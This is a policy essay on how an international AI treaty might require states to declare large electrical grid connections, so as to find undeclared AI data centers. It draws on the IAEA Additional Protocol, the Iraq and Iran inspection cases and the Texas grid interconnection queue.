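# Declaring large electrical connections under an international AI treaty

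## Why an AI treaty might ask about electricity

An international treaty on artificial intelligence could require each state to declare large electrical connections. States would report to an international inspectorate every site that may draw more than a set amount of power from the public electricity network, so that nobody could build a large AI data center unannounced. No such treaty exists. The idea is modeled on nuclear safeguards. Many states send the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) lists of sites and activities under the Additional Protocol, an agreement that widens what they must report. An AI treaty might cover electricity in a similar way because large numbers of AI chips use a great deal of power around the clock.

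### Power, energy and the connection to the grid

Developers train the most capable AI models on thousands of specialized chips that work on a single job for weeks or months. The Nvidia H100, which policy papers use as a yardstick, draws 700 watts, according to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). A hundred thousand of them would draw 70 megawatts. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025) gives about 130 megawatts for the same number of chips because it uses the data sheet for a complete server, which also has to power its processors, memory and fans. Cooling the building takes additional power.

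A large AI data center's power demand rarely drops for long. At the 2025 price that Scher and colleagues give (around $500,000 for 16 H100s), 100,000 chips cost about $3 billion, so their owner has a strong incentive to keep them busy at night and on weekends. The draw can swing within seconds as the chips in a training run switch between calculating and exchanging results, but it is fairly flat when averaged over a day.

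A megawatt measures power, the rate at which a site draws electricity. A megawatt-hour measures energy, and is the amount a site uses when it draws one megawatt for one hour. A data center that draws 130 megawatts all day uses 3,120 megawatt-hours, while a factory that draws 130 megawatts for one eight-hour shift uses 1,040. Both need the same connection, though the data center uses three times as much electricity. For a treaty, the main difference is that connection capacity is known earlier. Connection capacity is the most power a site may draw from the network, and it is written into a contract before the site uses any electricity. Megawatt-hours can be recorded only once the machines are running.

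A household gets its connection more or less on demand. A site that wants tens or hundreds of megawatts is what grid operators call a large load, big enough that they have to study it individually. The details vary from country to country, but the sequence is roughly this:

- The developer sends the utility or grid operator a request that names the place, the megawatts and the date.
- Engineers study whether the existing lines, transformers and power plants could carry the extra load, including on the worst day of the year and with a line out of service, and what the network would need if they could not.
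- The two sides sign an agreement that fixes the connection capacity, the timetable and who pays for the new equipment.
- Contractors build the substation and any new lines.
- The operator energizes the connection, that is, switches it on, often in stages as the halls fill with machines.

Getting a large electrical connection can take years, and the chips don't have to arrive until near the end. Each step also leaves documents with an organization other than the AI developer.

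### The data center that nobody reported

A treaty that limits AI training needs a unit for the limit. Most proposals use FLOP, the number of arithmetic operations a computer performs during a training run. For hardware, Scher and colleagues use the H100-equivalent, the computing capacity of one H100 chip, or 989 trillion operations per second at 16-bit precision. Multiplying capacity by running time gives the number of operations the hardware can perform. By their calculation, 16 H100s would need two years to perform 10^24 operations, the level above which they would ban training (they assume 8-bit arithmetic and chips at half their peak speed). A cluster of 100,000 H100s would take under three hours.

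One large site outside the system could break the limit in a morning. Inspectors can count chips, install cameras and read logs in a data center they know about, but these measures don't help find one that the state has left off its list. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) lists ways of finding such sites: inspections, documents from companies that supply data center components, satellite and infrared images, news reports and social media posts. These methods might work because large-scale AI development needs substantial hardware in big clusters, which outsiders can monitor more easily than data or algorithms, according to the UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*. It includes the energy consumption of AI chips among the things a verification system could track.

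Judgments about how large a data center could be and still escape notice have not yet been tested. Scher and colleagues estimate that sites with more than 100,000 H100-equivalents are hard to hide, and that intelligence services could probably locate sites with around 10,000. They say it is unclear whether sites with 1,000 could be found.

### What existing proposals ask about power

The most detailed draft is by Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that regards superintelligent AI as a threat to human survival. In their November 2025 draft, the United States and China lead a coalition of states, and each holds a veto on its Executive Council. A Coalition Technical Body receives declarations and coordinates monitoring. The draft bans training runs above 10^24 FLOP for everyone and requires prior approval for runs between 10^22 and 10^24. Smaller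 runs need no approval.

Under this draft, states must declare chips. Any set of AI chips with more capacity than 16 H100-equivalents counts as a "covered chip cluster" if the chips share a location, have fast links between them or work together over a network. A set of chips can also qualify under a second test, based on memory. Covered chip clusters may exist only in facilities that the state has declared. Within 120 days of the agreement's entry into force, each state must submit a register with the location, type and quantity of the chips, their serial numbers where available, and the links between them. It must update the register at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before it moves any chips. The register does not have to include electrical capacity.

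An appendix on how to locate chips lists power monitoring as one of eleven methods. Scher and colleagues reason that a site with hundreds of thousands of chips uses as much power as a small city and needs transmission lines that are visible even in publicly available satellite images. Burying the lines would take a long time, and the digging would be visible to satellites. Inspectors would visit any facility with anomalously high power use, and Scher and colleagues suggest that they might visit every aluminum smelter to make sure that none has become a hidden data center. They rate power monitoring as very useful for international verification at 10,000 and at 100,000 H100-equivalents, and give it no mark at 1,000 or below. For a government searching its own territory, they rate it as somewhat useful but unreliable, presumably because the government can learn more from sales records and by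 using its legal powers.

To call a site's power use anomalous, an inspector needs to know what the site is supposed to be and how much power it is supposed to draw, but the draft creates no list with that information. The closest equivalent is in a separate appendix on how states might build up to the full agreement, in which the United States and China give each other annual confidential disclosures that include "data center locations and capacities." It is unclear whether "capacities" means megawatts or chips.

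Older work treats electricity use as something a state finds out about its rivals. In *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024) list energy monitoring among ten methods and class it with national technical means, the satellites and other tools that a state can use without the other side's permission. Passive monitoring would use grid data obtained through espionage, and active monitoring would use devices that measure grid activity. They would estimate how many operations a data center has performed from the energy it receives, though they concede that the estimate may be good enough to detect only large violations. As a precedent, they cite economists who compared China's reported growth with its energy consumption and suspected exaggeration where the two diverged. That comparison covers a whole economy, and identifying one building seems a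 very different task. Scher and Thiergart likewise suggest surveillance of power grids and off-grid generation to detect large AI data centers.

A more recent proposal gives power a bigger role. Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, in *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, a post that Uppsala University published in June 2026, started from a database of 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 arms control treaties. They found that treaties with many members used inspectors from an institution about ten times as often as bilateral treaties did (47.4% against 4.9%), and that such inspectors relied on remote monitoring eight to nine times as often as inspectors whom one state sends to another. On that basis they propose a new organization with three layers of checks:

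- A monitoring network comes first and runs continuously on power-grid data, semiconductor export data, patterns in the use of cloud services, and telemetry that companies volunteer.
- On-site inspections follow when the network shows an anomaly or a state asks for one, and the largest facilities also get routine visits.
- Some anomalies in computing activity trigger a challenge inspection automatically, so that no state has to accuse another.

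The historical pattern supports the choice of an institution and of remote monitoring. It offers little evidence on whether grid data would reveal a data center, since the treaties in the database run from 1959 to 2015 and concern weapons. The post also does not specify who would supply the grid data. Andersson Sundén and colleagues expect individual states to keep control of some power monitoring, so the first layer would depend on what those states choose to share. *How to Catch a GPU*, a July 2026 survey of verification methods, similarly notes that power monitoring needs the cooperation of utilities, which limits its use between adversaries.

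No known published proposal includes a duty to declare grid connections, though one may exist because the literature is growing quickly. For now, the duty is best understood as a new combination of parts that others have proposed separately.

### How declaring a connection differs from declaring chips

The most obvious difference between declaring chips and declaring electrical connections is who has the information. The owner of a cluster knows how many chips it contains, and perhaps the supplier does too. The utility and the grid operator have the connection on file because they had to plan for it. If a treaty required both declarations, a state that wanted to hide a large site would have to falsify two sets of records and keep them consistent. How much harder that makes hiding a site depends on whether the government also controls the utility. Declaring connections would also require every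 state to hand over information that Wasil and colleagues expected a state to steal.

A connection declaration would also give earlier notice than a chip register, which covers clusters that already exist or chips that are about to move. The inspectorate could receive the declaration when the developer signs with the grid operator, when there may be nothing on the site yet for a satellite to photograph.

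A large electrical connection is in one respect easier to define than an AI chip. Scher and colleagues admit that no bright line separates AI chips from other advanced chips, whereas a connection can be defined by its capacity in megawatts, whatever it feeds. But the list would then include many sites of no interest to the treaty, such as smelters, desalination plants and cryptocurrency mines. *How to Catch a GPU* cites a US Energy Information Administration count of 137 cryptocurrency mines in the United States alone, with an estimated combined capacity of 10,275 megawatts. That is an average of 75 megawatts each, and the largest reach 500. For data centers proper, the same survey cites a 2023 estimate by Konstantin Pilz and Lennart Heim of between 335 and 1,325 worldwide above 10 megawatts, and warns that this is probably an undercount.

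The connection duty does not work for small clusters. By Scher and Thiergart's figure, 16 H100s in their servers draw about 20 kilowatts, far too little for a grid operator to study the connection individually. Even at 100 kilowatts, according to *How to Catch a GPU*, a cluster has no power signature that would distinguish it from the outside, and millions of ordinary businesses draw about as much. A site of any size that generates its own electricity might not appear in the grid operator's files. The duty could therefore only supplement a chip register, and only for large sites.

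Declaring electrical connections might be useful because inspectors could compare them with the chip register. Suppose a state registers 10,000 H100-equivalents at a site, where the servers would need about 13 megawatts, and declares a 200-megawatt connection for the same address. There may be an innocent reason, such as room for later expansion, but the inspectorate would know where to go and what to ask, which it could not have learned from the chip register alone.

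Scher and colleagues argue that electricity data is generally less sensitive than other intelligence, and so easier for states to share. That seems right for a smelter, but the UN Scientific Advisory Board warns that even basic facts about a data center, such as its location or computing capacity, could reveal other information that a state considers strategically sensitive. A complete list of a country's large loads would also be of some use to anyone who wanted to attack its grid, so the inspectorate would have to keep it confidential.

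### The diplomatic position at the end of 2026

Governments have so far agreed to much less than this. In late September, the American and Chinese presidents agreed to set up an AI safety channel (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026) and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that was to meet by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). Days before the two men met again in Shenzhen on November 19, the US-funded broadcaster VOA (2026), citing Reuters, reported that a mechanism for warning each other of serious AI incidents was not yet operational. After the summit, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that both presidents wanted humans involved in any military decision that AI makes (Rediff, *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations*, 2026). Neither government has explained how anyone would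 monitor compliance, according to TechRadar's *US government says Trump and Xi both believe humans should always be*. Support for an inspecting body has come from other countries. In September, on the margins of the UN General Assembly, 22 countries adopted a declaration that calls for common standards and joint reporting of serious safety incidents, and for states to consider an international institution to oversee AI. The United States, China, Britain and France did not sign, the Greek trade outlet Infocom reported. Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, one of the organizers, said he personally preferred a new body within the UN, modeled on the IAEA.

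## What states declare under the Additional Protocol

The Additional Protocol gives the IAEA, which Stubb takes as the model for an AI inspectorate, much of its ability to look for hidden sites. The agency's Board of Governors approved the model text in May 1997 as INFCIRC/540. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Safeguards Agreements with the International Atomic Energy Agency* (2026) reprints that text and lists the states that have joined. Each state signs its own protocol with the agency. A state that has placed all its nuclear material under safeguards must accept every measure in the model text, but the five states that the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) recognizes as nuclear powers can choose which measures to accept.

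### The program that inspectors missed

The NPT obliges its non-nuclear-weapon states to conclude a comprehensive safeguards agreement with the IAEA. Under such an agreement, the state keeps accounts of its nuclear material, mostly uranium and plutonium, and inspectors compare the accounts with what they count and measure on site. For decades the agency concentrated on material and activities that states had declared. Then it emerged that Iraq had been running a secret nuclear weapons program despite having such an agreement. According to the IAEA, that discovery and later events in North Korea showed that inspectors also had to look for undeclared material and activities. Existing agreements allowed some of this work, but the rest required new legal authority.

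Iraq's accounts of its declared material were in fairly good order. When inspectors arrived at the Tuwaitha nuclear center after the 1991 Gulf War, they quickly established where most of the safeguarded material was, according to the IAEA Bulletin (1992). Iraq had moved some highly enriched uranium during the bombing and buried it in farmland, but readily told the inspectors where it was.

Iraq had not declared its large enrichment plant at Tarmiya, 30 kilometers northwest of Baghdad. The plant used calutrons, machines that separate uranium isotopes with powerful electromagnets. According to the Federation of American Scientists, a US nonprofit that tracks nuclear weapons, the plant was designed for 90 calutrons, and the eight running by September 1990 had produced about half a kilogram of uranium enriched to 4%. The Federation also says that Tarmiya had no visible electrical supply, because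 a 30-kilovolt underground cable fed it from a 150-megawatt substation several kilometers away. Iraq told the first inspection team that the site made transformers. Workers had laid fresh concrete to hide where machinery had stood, and painted the walls to hide traces of uranium.

Better accounting at Tuwaitha wouldn't have uncovered any of this. The Additional Protocol therefore requires states to report things that contain no nuclear material but that a nuclear program needs.

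### What Article 2 covers

Article 2 lists what a state must declare, starting with places the IAEA already knows about. For each nuclear site, the state provides a map and a general description of every building, including its use and, unless the use makes them obvious, its contents. A site is the area that the state marks out in the design information for a nuclear facility, even one that has closed down. The area must include any installation next to the facility that provides or uses essential services, such as waste treatment. Some smaller places also count as sites, such as those with hot cells, the shielded chambers in which operators handle highly radioactive material.

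A state must declare the location and general nature of research and development on the nuclear fuel cycle, even if it involves no nuclear material, when the government funds, controls or specifically authorizes the work, or has someone do it on its behalf. The fuel cycle here includes uranium conversion and enrichment, fuel fabrication, reactors and reprocessing, but not basic science or medical applications. For research with no such government link, the state need only make "every reasonable effort" to report it, and only if it concerns enrichment, reprocessing or certain highly radioactive wastes. An AI treaty that copied this split would apply the weaker duty to many of the largest data centers, where declarations matter most, because private companies own them.

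An annex to the protocol lists the manufacturing activities that states declare, such as making rotor tubes for centrifuges or building hot cells. For each location where one of these activities takes place, the state describes the scale of operations. A rotor tube factory may never receive any uranium, but a state needs the tubes before it can enrich uranium with its own centrifuges.

The state reports the location of each uranium mine and each plant that concentrates uranium or thorium ore, whether it is operating, and how much it could produce in a year. It also reports the country's total current production, and the figure for a single mine if the IAEA asks. The protocol explicitly does not require detailed accounting for any of this. These reports are probably the protocol's closest equivalent to declaring connection capacity, because the state reports what a mine could produce without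 inspectors weighing the ore.

A state must report each location that holds more than ten metric tons of uranium or twenty of thorium that is not yet pure enough for fuel or enrichment. Someone could evade this rule by spreading the material over many small stores, so locations with more than one ton also count toward a national total, which the state must report if it exceeds the same ten or twenty tons. Similarly, exports to one country for non-nuclear uses count together if they add up to more than the threshold within a year. A treaty on electrical connections would need a comparable rule for a developer who splits one large load into several small ones.

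A second annex lists equipment and non-nuclear materials whose exports the state must report. Each report gives the item, the quantity, the date and the place where the buyer intends to use it. The IAEA can check the report against another government's account by asking the importing state to confirm the details. Article 2 also covers nuclear material that the IAEA has exempted from safeguards, some wastes, operating information that the state and the IAEA agree on, and the state's approved plans for its fuel cycle over the next ten years. None of these items concerns a site's electricity supply.

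### Deadlines

Article 3 sets a different timetable for different information:

| What the state provides | When |
|---|---|
| First declaration of sites, research, manufacturing, mines, stocks and ten-year plans | Within 180 days of the protocol's entry into force |
| Update of that declaration | By 15 May each year, for the previous calendar year, even if nothing has changed |
| Exports of listed equipment and materials | Every quarter, within 60 days of the quarter's end |
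| Confirmation of an import | Within 60 days of the IAEA's request |
| Notice of further processing of certain wastes | 180 days beforehand |

The annual update is slow. If a state puts up a new building on a nuclear site in early January, the IAEA may not hear of it until 15 May of the following year, more than 16 months later. An export in early January would appear in a report by the end of May the same year. The chip register that Scher and colleagues propose would need an update at least every 90 days.

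The IAEA has a faster rule for new nuclear facilities, known as modified Code 3.1, but it belongs to the comprehensive safeguards agreement and its technical arrangements. *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026), a June IAEA report on Iran, states that a state must submit design information as soon as anyone decides to build a nuclear facility or authorizes its construction, and provide more as the design develops. Under the original rule, the information was normally due only 180 days before nuclear material arrived. A duty to declare an electrical connection when the developer signs with the grid operator would resemble modified Code 3.1 more than anything in the Additional Protocol.

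### Questions, visits and secrets

The IAEA can ask a state to expand on or clarify anything it has declared. If the agency suspects that activities at a place outside a site are connected with the site, it can also ask what those activities are and who carries them out. When a declaration conflicts with other information, the agency must normally let the state explain before it requests a visit. It can skip this step if the delay would defeat the purpose of the visit, but it can't draw conclusions until the state has had a chance to answer.

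The protocol calls inspectors' visits "complementary access." The IAEA must give at least 24 hours' written notice, with its reasons and a list of what the inspectors will do. If inspectors are already visiting a site for another purpose, they can ask to see any other place on it with two hours' notice, or less in exceptional circumstances. Visits take place during normal working hours unless the state agrees otherwise, and government representatives may accompany the inspectors as long as they don't delay them. The IAEA must not "mechanistically or systematically" verify everything a state has declared. It selects places on nuclear sites to look for undeclared material and activities, and it visits factories and laboratories to resolve a question or inconsistency.

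What inspectors may do depends on where they are:

- They can go anywhere on a nuclear site, look around, take environmental samples, measure radiation and attach seals.
- At a factory or laboratory that the state has reported, they can also examine production and shipping records. If the state can't provide access, it must make every reasonable effort to satisfy the agency by other means.
- Anywhere else in the country, the IAEA can name a location, but only to take samples of air, water, soil, vegetation or dust from surfaces. Inspectors can look around and measure radiation there only if the samples leave the question open.

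A state can request managed access when a visit might expose commercial secrets, compromise safety or security, or reveal information that would help someone else build a weapon. It may tell the agency in advance which places it considers sensitive. The protocol leaves the details to the state and the agency. In practice, staff might cover equipment or switch off a screen. But managed access must not prevent inspectors from doing the work needed to credibly establish that the location has no undeclared nuclear material or activities.

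Article 15 also requires the IAEA to maintain a strict confidentiality regime for what it learns. The regime covers how staff handle information, the terms of their employment and what happens after a suspected leak. The Board approves the regime and reviews it periodically. An AI inspectorate could adopt similar rules for its list of large loads.

### Who has joined

The James Martin Center counted 144 states with a protocol in force at the end of 2025, plus Euratom, the European atomic energy community. Guinea and Somalia joined in 2026, according to the European Union's *EU Statement on Agenda item 5(c)* (2026), bringing the total to 146 states. The protocol is voluntary, and Argentina, Brazil, Egypt and Saudi Arabia are among the states that have not signed one. Some signatories took a long time to bring theirs into force, including the United States, which signed in June 1998 and did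 so in January 2009.

For a state with both agreements, the IAEA can eventually conclude that all nuclear material in the country remained in peaceful activities, which it calls the broader conclusion. Without this conclusion, the IAEA can vouch only for the material that the state declared. In June 2026 the European Union noted that the IAEA had drawn the broader conclusion for 75 states and was still evaluating 63 others. Evaluation can take many years. Morocco's protocol entered into force in 2011, and the IAEA first drew the conclusion for Morocco in its report on 2024. States can also lose the conclusion for reasons beyond their control. Ukraine has lost it because the war prevents inspectors from verifying some of its declared material.

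The reliability of the broader conclusion is hard to judge because a well-hidden program would leave no sign that the conclusion was wrong. States with nothing to hide are also more likely to accept the protocol and cooperate, so the 75 good results aren't strong evidence that the system would catch a state determined to cheat.

### South Korea and Iran

Having to prepare a declaration seems to have made South Korea's government look into what its own laboratories had done. The country's protocol entered into force on 19 February 2004, so its first declaration was due in mid-August. That month the government told the IAEA that scientists at a state research institute had used lasers to enrich a tiny amount of uranium in 2000, an experiment it had not reported before. Inspectors then examined this and older experiments. An AI treaty might similarly lead a ministry that has never listed its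 country's largest electricity users to look into them. But the South Korean case involved a small experiment and a government willing to report it, so it offers little evidence on whether a declaration would expose a large program that a government wanted to hide.

Iran signed its protocol in December 2003 but never brought it into force. It applied the protocol provisionally, which the model text allows, until February 2006, and resumed in January 2016 under the nuclear deal with the United States and other powers. It stopped again in February 2021 on the orders of its parliament, after almost three years of renewed American sanctions, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, a US research and advocacy group. Since then Iran has not updated its declarations, and the IAEA has not been able to make any complementary visits. The agency says that until Iran applies the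 protocol, it can't give credible assurance that the country has no undeclared nuclear material or activities.

Inspectors could still visit Iran's declared nuclear facilities after 2021, but they lost that access when Israel and then the United States attacked nuclear sites there in June 2025. The IAEA withdrew its inspectors for safety reasons, and Iran passed a law suspending cooperation. Iran and the IAEA agreed on inspection procedures in September 2025, but Iran declared the agreement void in November. The United States and Israel began further attacks in February 2026. Iran has argued that the attacks and the continuing threats make normal safeguards "legally untenable and materially impracticable."

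The IAEA no longer knows where Iran's enriched uranium is. It estimated that Iran's stockpile on 13 June 2025 included 440.9 kilograms enriched up to 60%, a short step from weapons grade. Commercial satellite images have since shown regular vehicle traffic at the entrance to a tunnel complex at Isfahan where Iran had stored some of the material. The images can't show what the vehicles carried or what remains inside, so the agency asked to visit. An AI inspectorate relying on satellites would have much the same difficulty with a large industrial building whose owner refused to let inspectors in.

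By November 2026, inspectors had returned only to the Bushehr nuclear power plant. The IAEA's Board referred Iran to the UN Security Council in September, the first such referral in 20 years (Hürriyet Daily News, *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*). Iran says discussions about monitoring can't go ahead while it faces military threats (Associated Press, *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed*, 2026). The United States, Britain, France and Germany jointly accused Iran of "stonewalling" (Murphy, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites*, Reuters, 19 November 2026).

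Iran's case suggests two problems for a treaty on electrical connections. First, a state that applies its obligations only provisionally can stop with little legal difficulty. Everyone will notice, but the inspectorate's information will immediately start to go out of date. Second, a state that expects an attack has an obvious reason to withhold a current list of its most important sites, whether or not such a list has ever helped anyone choose targets.

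### The American exclusion

States that the NPT recognizes as nuclear powers have much more freedom to choose which measures they accept. When the Board approved the model text, it asked the IAEA's Director General to negotiate a protocol with each of these states, containing only the measures that state had identified as useful. All five (the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France) have brought a protocol into force.

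The United States accepted the whole model text, but with a national-security exclusion. It can deny the IAEA access to activities of direct national security significance and to the locations and information associated with them. It decides for itself which activities qualify. The State Department recommended the protocol for the Senate's approval on these terms in *U.S.-IAEA Safeguards Agreement* (2002).

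The exclusion does limited harm in the nuclear system. Nobody expects inspectors to show that the United States has no nuclear weapons, since the NPT permits it to have them. American declarations are useful mainly because they give the IAEA information about exports and show other countries that the United States accepts some of the same burdens.

Under an AI treaty like the one Scher and colleagues drafted, the United States and China would be the states whose AI development most needed checking. If either could leave a data center off its declaration because its armed forces or intelligence services used it, the declaration might omit the sites that worried the other side. A narrower exclusion could work better. For example, a state might have to declare the location and capacity of every large connection but could restrict what inspectors saw inside some buildings, as managed access allows.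 Even that would reveal more about military facilities than the United States agreed to reveal under the nuclear protocol.

### How much of the model carries over

In *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, Krawec (2026) examines 24 tools that the IAEA uses to evaluate a state's nuclear program and looks for possible AI counterparts. She takes no position on whether the world needs an "IAEA for AI." She discusses three of the tools in detail and rates the feasibility of their AI counterparts. A shared database of news reports, company announcements and other open sources rates high because researchers could build one without anyone's permission. Voluntary reporting by AI developers rates medium. An inventory of all the hardware in a data center, modeled on the itemized lists of nuclear material that facilities send to the IAEA, rates low because it would need a central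 body with the power to demand it.

Krawec's hardware inventory covers everything from chips to cooling systems, but not the electrical connection. A compulsory declaration of connections would presumably rate low as well, for the same reason, though it might be somewhat easier to introduce because utilities already hold the information. Krawec attributes the IAEA's effectiveness to its comparison of what states report, what inspectors find and what the agency learns from other sources. A list of connections would add to the first of these, and its value would depend on how much information the inspectorate had from the other two.

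The idea of reporting supporting activities also applies well to electricity. A large AI data center on the public grid needs a connection before its chips can run, just as an enrichment plant needs rotor tubes before it can enrich uranium. In both cases, the state gives inspectors a place to start by reporting something that is legal and harmless by itself. States already keep their own nuclear accounts, so relying on government reports would not be new.

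The protocol's regular updates would also suit an AI treaty, with shorter deadlines. The Board can keep the list current by amending the annexes on the advice of a group of experts, and the changes take effect four months later without a new round of ratification. If an AI treaty put its megawatt threshold in such an annex, the threshold could be lowered as chips became more energy-efficient.

The protocol's right to visit would only partly carry over to an AI treaty. At a declared connection, inspectors might need just a few minutes to see whether a hall contains furnaces or servers, although working out what the servers are doing would take much longer. Undeclared sites would be harder to check, because the protocol relies on environmental samples there. Nuclear work leaves particles that are hard to remove completely, which is presumably why the Iraqis painted the walls at Tarmiya. AI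 training leaves no such particles, so a treaty would have to let inspectors look inside an undeclared site from the start or measure the electricity going into it. Governments have not accepted a general right of that kind in the nuclear system.

The biggest difference between nuclear declarations and declarations of electrical connections is that nuclear declarations rest on a controlled material. The Additional Protocol supplements an agreement under which the state already accounts for its uranium and plutonium, and each item on the Protocol's list matters because of how it could be used with that material. Any industry can use electricity, so Iraq's claim that Tarmiya was a transformer factory would not have stood out in a list of large industrial loads. The Chemical Weapons Convention also covers ordinary industry and uses tonnage thresholds to limit what companies have to declare,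 but those thresholds apply to particular chemicals.

The Additional Protocol depends on the nuclear material accounts that states keep under their safeguards agreements. A list of electrical connections would similarly need the register of AI chips that Scher and colleagues propose, which would be the closest equivalent to those accounts.

Nuclear material can also leave the reporting system in a way that an electrical connection can't. Under Article 2, a state no longer has to report uranium used in products such as ceramics and alloys once it has reached its final non-nuclear form. An inspectorate could visit a smelter and confirm that it makes aluminum, but the owner might later clear the building and fill it with servers, using the same connection.

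## What would count as a declarable connection

A developer might ask a grid operator for 500 megawatts, sign a contract for 300, switch on 100 in the first year and never draw more than 80. If the treaty's threshold were 200 megawatts, only the requested and contracted figures would make the site declarable. Besides setting the threshold, the treaty would have to specify which of these figures a state must report, what counts as one site, and whether the duty to declare covers every large load or only data centers.

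### Requested, contracted, energized or measured

| Figure | When it exists | What it catches | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capacity requested | When the developer applies | Almost every project that wants grid power, often years ahead | The difference between a real project and a speculative one |
| Capacity contracted | When the developer and the grid operator sign | Projects with money behind them, usually before the machines arrive | Power from sources other than the grid |
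| Capacity energized | When the operator switches on each stage | Sites that can already run machines | Anything still under construction |
| Peak power measured | After the site has been running for some time | What the site actually takes from the grid | Halls still waiting for chips, and power from batteries or generators on the site |

In Texas, requests to connect to the grid have far exceeded construction. By July 2026, large users had asked the Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT), which runs most of the state's grid, for 474 gigawatts. About 90% of that was for data centers, according to POWER Magazine's *Abbott Orders Full Audit of Texas Data Center Interconnection Queue*. The total was more than five times the grid's record demand of 91 gigawatts. At the end of 2024, the queue was 63 gigawatts, as McEntush notes in *Why Texas Is Making Data Centers Wait* (2026), an essay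 for the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz.

Much of the queue is speculative. Developers apply at several sites and plan to build at whichever proves best, according to BIC Magazine's *Texas grid sees 233 GW in data center requests*, and McEntush adds that many have no customer yet. Thomas Gleeson, who chairs Texas's utility regulator, said in June that "a lot of that load will not actually come here" (Kern, *Texas’ First Data-Center Permit After The Freeze*, 2026).

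ERCOT (2026) said in its monthly report for April that applicants had not yet submitted any studies for 321 gigawatts of requests, and that it was reviewing another 93.7 gigawatts. Large loads with a combined peak of 5.9 gigawatts were running, and a further 3.2 gigawatts had permission to switch on but were not yet operating.

The 5.9 gigawatts is little more than 1% of the July queue. Most applicants expect to be operating by 2030, according to Texas Energy Report's *PUC Approves ERCOT’s Batch Zero Process for Connecting Large Electricity Users* (2026), so part of the gap is the time it takes to build. An audit of the queue, which ERCOT aims to report on by 10 December, may show how much of the rest of the gap is speculation.

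If a treaty required Texas to declare every connection request, the inspectorate would receive entries for many data centers that nobody will build, and duplicate entries for some of the others. The excess entries might help a country that wanted to hide something. Texas has tried to reduce its own queue with a 2025 law, Senate Bill 6, which requires applicants for loads of 75 megawatts or more to show that they control the land, make financial commitments and disclose any similar requests elsewhere in the state. A treaty could instead have national authorities keep requests on file and show them to inspectors who had a question about a particular place.

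Energized capacity has the opposite problem, because large campuses switch on in stages. Oracle told investors in September 2026 that six of the eight buildings at its Stargate campus in Abilene, Texas, were complete. Kern reports that Epoch AI, a research institute, puts those six at 618 megawatts. If states declared only energized capacity, the inspectorate would learn about such a campus one building at a time and wouldn't know its full size until the last building switched on.

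Measured peaks come later still, and the site's owner can influence them. In Texas, a large user's share of transmission costs depends on its demand during the grid's busiest 15 minutes in each of the four summer months. When demand on the grid reached its record in July, some large users were probably cutting back, discharging batteries or switching to their own generators, according to Morning Energy's *Load at Play* (2026), an industry newsletter. Meter readings from those 15 minutes would make these users look smaller than they are. ERCOT partly avoids this in its own count by using each site's highest draw at any time (*Large Load Interconnection Status Update*, 2026). But if a site runs its own generators all year, the meter never records the load they supply.

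Contracted capacity therefore seems the best trigger for a declaration. It is the first figure that usually commits the developer to significant spending, and it comes with a signed document that inspectors can ask to see. Energized capacity and measured peaks would still be useful as later updates to the same entry. In some countries a ministry allocates power without a contract, so an official allocation should count as well. A developer might start building before signing anything, so the duty to declare should begin with the contract or the start of construction, whichever comes first.

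### Every large load, or only data centers

Texas uses both categories. ABC13's *As data centers seek to tap Texas’ energy* reports that the state's "large loads" for grid connections include data centers, cryptocurrency mines and industrial plants. The audit that Governor Greg Abbott ordered in August 2026 covers only data centers.

A treaty duty limited to data centers would produce a shorter list and burden fewer owners. The owner of a smelter, a chip factory or a desalination plant could fairly ask why an AI inspectorate needs to know how much power the site can draw. Competitors could use that figure to estimate the site's output. Governments might also be reluctant to hand over a list that would amount to a map of their heavy industry, including arms factories.

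However, the state would then decide how to classify each site. A government could call a hidden data center a transformer factory, as Iraq did with its enrichment plant at Tarmiya, and leave it off the list. Inspectors would then have no declaration to question. Even an honest government would have trouble classifying some sites, such as a car factory with a large computer hall.

If the duty covered every large load, the state would have to list the supposed factory's address and capacity. It could still lie about the use, but a visit would probably expose the lie. Scher and colleagues suggest visits to every aluminum smelter. They would also have the international verification effort investigate all sites with especially high or anomalous power use, including desalination plants, by about the tenth day of the agreement. That schedule would be very tight if inspectors first had to find the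 sites, but an all-load declaration would give them most of the addresses.

In Texas, the extra paperwork for new connections might be modest, since only about 10% of the requested capacity is for anything other than data centers. Other industries probably account for a much larger share of existing connections, and of connections in countries without a data center boom.

A list of data centers would be enough if the treaty is meant only to keep track of those in honest states, but it would leave out hidden ones. If the treaty is meant to find those, a duty to declare every large connection, whatever its use, seems worth the extra work. The treaty could reduce that work by requiring only a short form from ordinary industry, covering the site's location, owner, capacity and use.

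### Where one site ends

A campus may have several connections, each below the threshold, so a treaty would need a rule for adding them together. Three 60-megawatt buildings on neighboring plots, for example, would draw as much power as one 180-megawatt building. Many data centers can fall below a threshold. In Texas, developers had proposed more than 150 that would draw between 25 and 75 megawatts, and these fell outside Governor Abbott's pause on approvals and only had to answer a survey, according to KERA News' *Gov. Abbott has ordered a 'pause' on data center approvals* (2026).

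A test of common ownership alone could miss a developer who sets up a separate company for each plot. In its audit, Texas asks for each project's ownership and "controlling interests," according to Texas Public Radio's *Gov. Greg Abbott pauses new data centers* (2026). A treaty could require the same information and add physical tests, such as whether the buildings share a substation or a private data link.

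Rules about neighboring sites would not catch data centers in different cities that work together. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* warns that several sites with perhaps 5,000 chips each could jointly carry out a large training run. The treaty would have to rely on the chip register, which also covers chips linked over a network, to catch such sites.

Some other cases are difficult because the connection says little about who uses the power or what for:

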